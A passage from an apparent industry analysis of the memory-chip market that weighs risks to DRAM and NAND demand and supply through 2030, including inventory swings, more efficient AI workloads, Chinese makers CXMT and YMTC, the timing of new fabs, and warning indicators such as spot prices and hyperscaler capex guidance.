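Orders would fall 14% if customers' memory use stayed the same. If use were growing 25% a year, orders would rise by only about 7%. A change in stocks alone could therefore slow demand by more than the model assumes.

Some buyers, including Dell, probably have extra stock. TrendForce's weak scenario, in which DRAM prices fall in late 2027, assumes that buyers across the supply chain start using up their inventories.

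The makers reply that take-or-pay contracts discourage duplicate orders, but these contracts cover only part of their output. In the fourth quarter, some Chinese cloud companies cut planned purchases of server DRAM outside their long-term agreements, according to GeekRadar. North American cloud companies bought much of the memory that became available, so DRAM makers lost little business. The Chinese companies also cut planned purchases of storage drives, and North American buyers did not make up the difference. As of November, DRAM makers still had enough waiting customers to replace those who dropped out, but NAND makers did not.

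### Cheaper AI tasks

Engineers keep finding ways to run the same AI task with less computing and less memory. For example, storing the data a model keeps about a conversation at one byte per number instead of two halves the memory needed for that data. High memory prices give companies a strong reason to look for such savings, and companies are unlikely to undo them when prices fall. Goldman lists data center delays and more efficient use of memory as the main risks to its forecast.

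The standard answer comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because cheaper power was worth using for more things. Recent AI spending fits this pattern. In January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could train a strong model cheaply. The four hyperscalers still raised their capex by more than half in 2025 and again in 2026.

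Whether cheaper AI raises memory demand depends on how quickly use grows. If the memory needed for each task halves every year, demand for memory grows 25% only if the number of tasks grows 2.5 times:

2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

AI use has sometimes grown much faster than that. Google reported in May 2025 that it was processing about 50 times as many tokens a month as a year earlier. But much of that growth reflected a small starting base and free features such as AI answers in search. Jevons's argument holds as long as people have valuable new uses for AI and someone will pay for them, but it doesn't guarantee that use will grow 2.5 times every year until 2030.

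### CXMT and YMTC

Two Chinese companies, the DRAM maker CXMT and the NAND maker YMTC, could add supply that the three large makers don't control. Goldman assumes that CXMT's output in bits will grow 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. All three rates are above the roughly 25% that the makers expect for the industry in 2026.

CXMT is already large enough to affect the balance. Its third-quarter revenue of more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) was nearly 8% of world DRAM revenue. If it makes 8% of the world's DRAM bits in 2027, growth of 32% would add to world supply in 2028:

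0.08 × 32% = 2.6%

That is more than twice the 1.2% shortfall Goldman expects for 2028, so without CXMT's expansion Goldman would presumably be forecasting a much tighter market.

CXMT is less of a threat in the most profitable products. US export controls keep it from buying ASML's EUV machines, and its first high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will be HBM2E and HBM3, which are generations behind HBM4. Goldman expects it to have 6% of the HBM market in 2028. But it can affect prices elsewhere without selling to Nvidia. If CXMT supplies more of China's phones, PCs and servers, the Korean makers and Micron will have to find other buyers for the memory they would have sold there.

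YMTC is expanding in NAND, the market where a surplus looks closest. In September 2025 it set up a company for a third fab in Wuhan with 20.7 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) of capital. Since the United States restricted YMTC's purchases of American equipment in 2022, the company has replaced some of that equipment with Chinese machines. TrendForce estimates that the world's NAND makers could increase their output in bits by 25–30% in 2027, while SK Hynix expects the market to grow by a high-teens percentage. If both are right, supply will outgrow demand by about 8%.

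Chinese makers could also prolong a slump. CXMT kept expanding in 2023 while the three large makers cut back. State-backed investors may accept losses for longer than SK Hynix's or Micron's shareholders would, because China wants its own supply of memory even at a loss.

### When most of the new supply arrives

The largest additions to DRAM supply will reach customers in 2028 and 2029, as the first large group of new fabs raises its output. Samsung's HBM plant at Onyang, south of Seoul, should open in June 2028, about a year earlier than first planned. It will help turn more DRAM into HBM.

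A second group of fabs, including Micron's first in New York, will follow from around 2030. SK Hynix now plans to finish all four Yongin fabs by 2033 instead of 2045. It is investing 35.2 trillion won in the second Yongin fab and 19.1 trillion won in another at Cheongju, roughly $41 billion in total.

Prices could therefore weaken in 2028 if demand grows at an ordinary rate. The risk is greater in 2029 and 2030, because a slowdown in AI spending would then come when most of the first group of fabs is running and makers have already paid for many of the buildings in the second.

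### Measurements that would warn of a turn

**Inventories** show whether customers are using the memory they buy. Micron held more than 150 days of inventory in early 2023, even after writing off $1.4 billion of it. Memory makers' inventories usually rise only after buyers have stopped ordering, so those of Dell, AMD and other buyers should give an earlier warning. Rising inventories are most worrying when deliveries of finished servers aren't rising too.

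Spot prices gave an early warning of the last two slumps. In 2018 and 2021, the spot price of common DRAM chips fell below the contract price shortly before contract prices began to drop. But a few traders selling their stock can push spot prices down for a week or two, so a gap that lasts through a round of quarterly contract talks is a stronger warning.

**Renegotiated contracts** would be a later but more serious sign. Goldman estimates that conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32–54% below its main forecast over the next two years before customers had a real financial reason to default. Before defaulting, customers would probably ask for later deliveries. Makers might not announce such changes, but investors could look for Micron returning deposits early, a fall in its contracted revenue, or Samsung customers declining to add another year to their contracts.

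**Hyperscalers' guidance for 2027**, due mostly in late January and early February, will be the most important of these measurements for new fabs. TrendForce predicted in August that large cloud companies' capex would grow 50% in 2027. A much smaller increase could still sound impressive. To meet their October guidance, the four companies must spend about $215 billion in the last quarter of 2026, and four quarters at that rate come to:

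4 × 215 = $860 billion

A 2027 budget of $860 billion would be 18% larger than the 2026 total, but it would only match the annual rate of spending at the end of 2026. With memory prices still rising, the companies would buy less memory each quarter than they were buying when they announced the budget.
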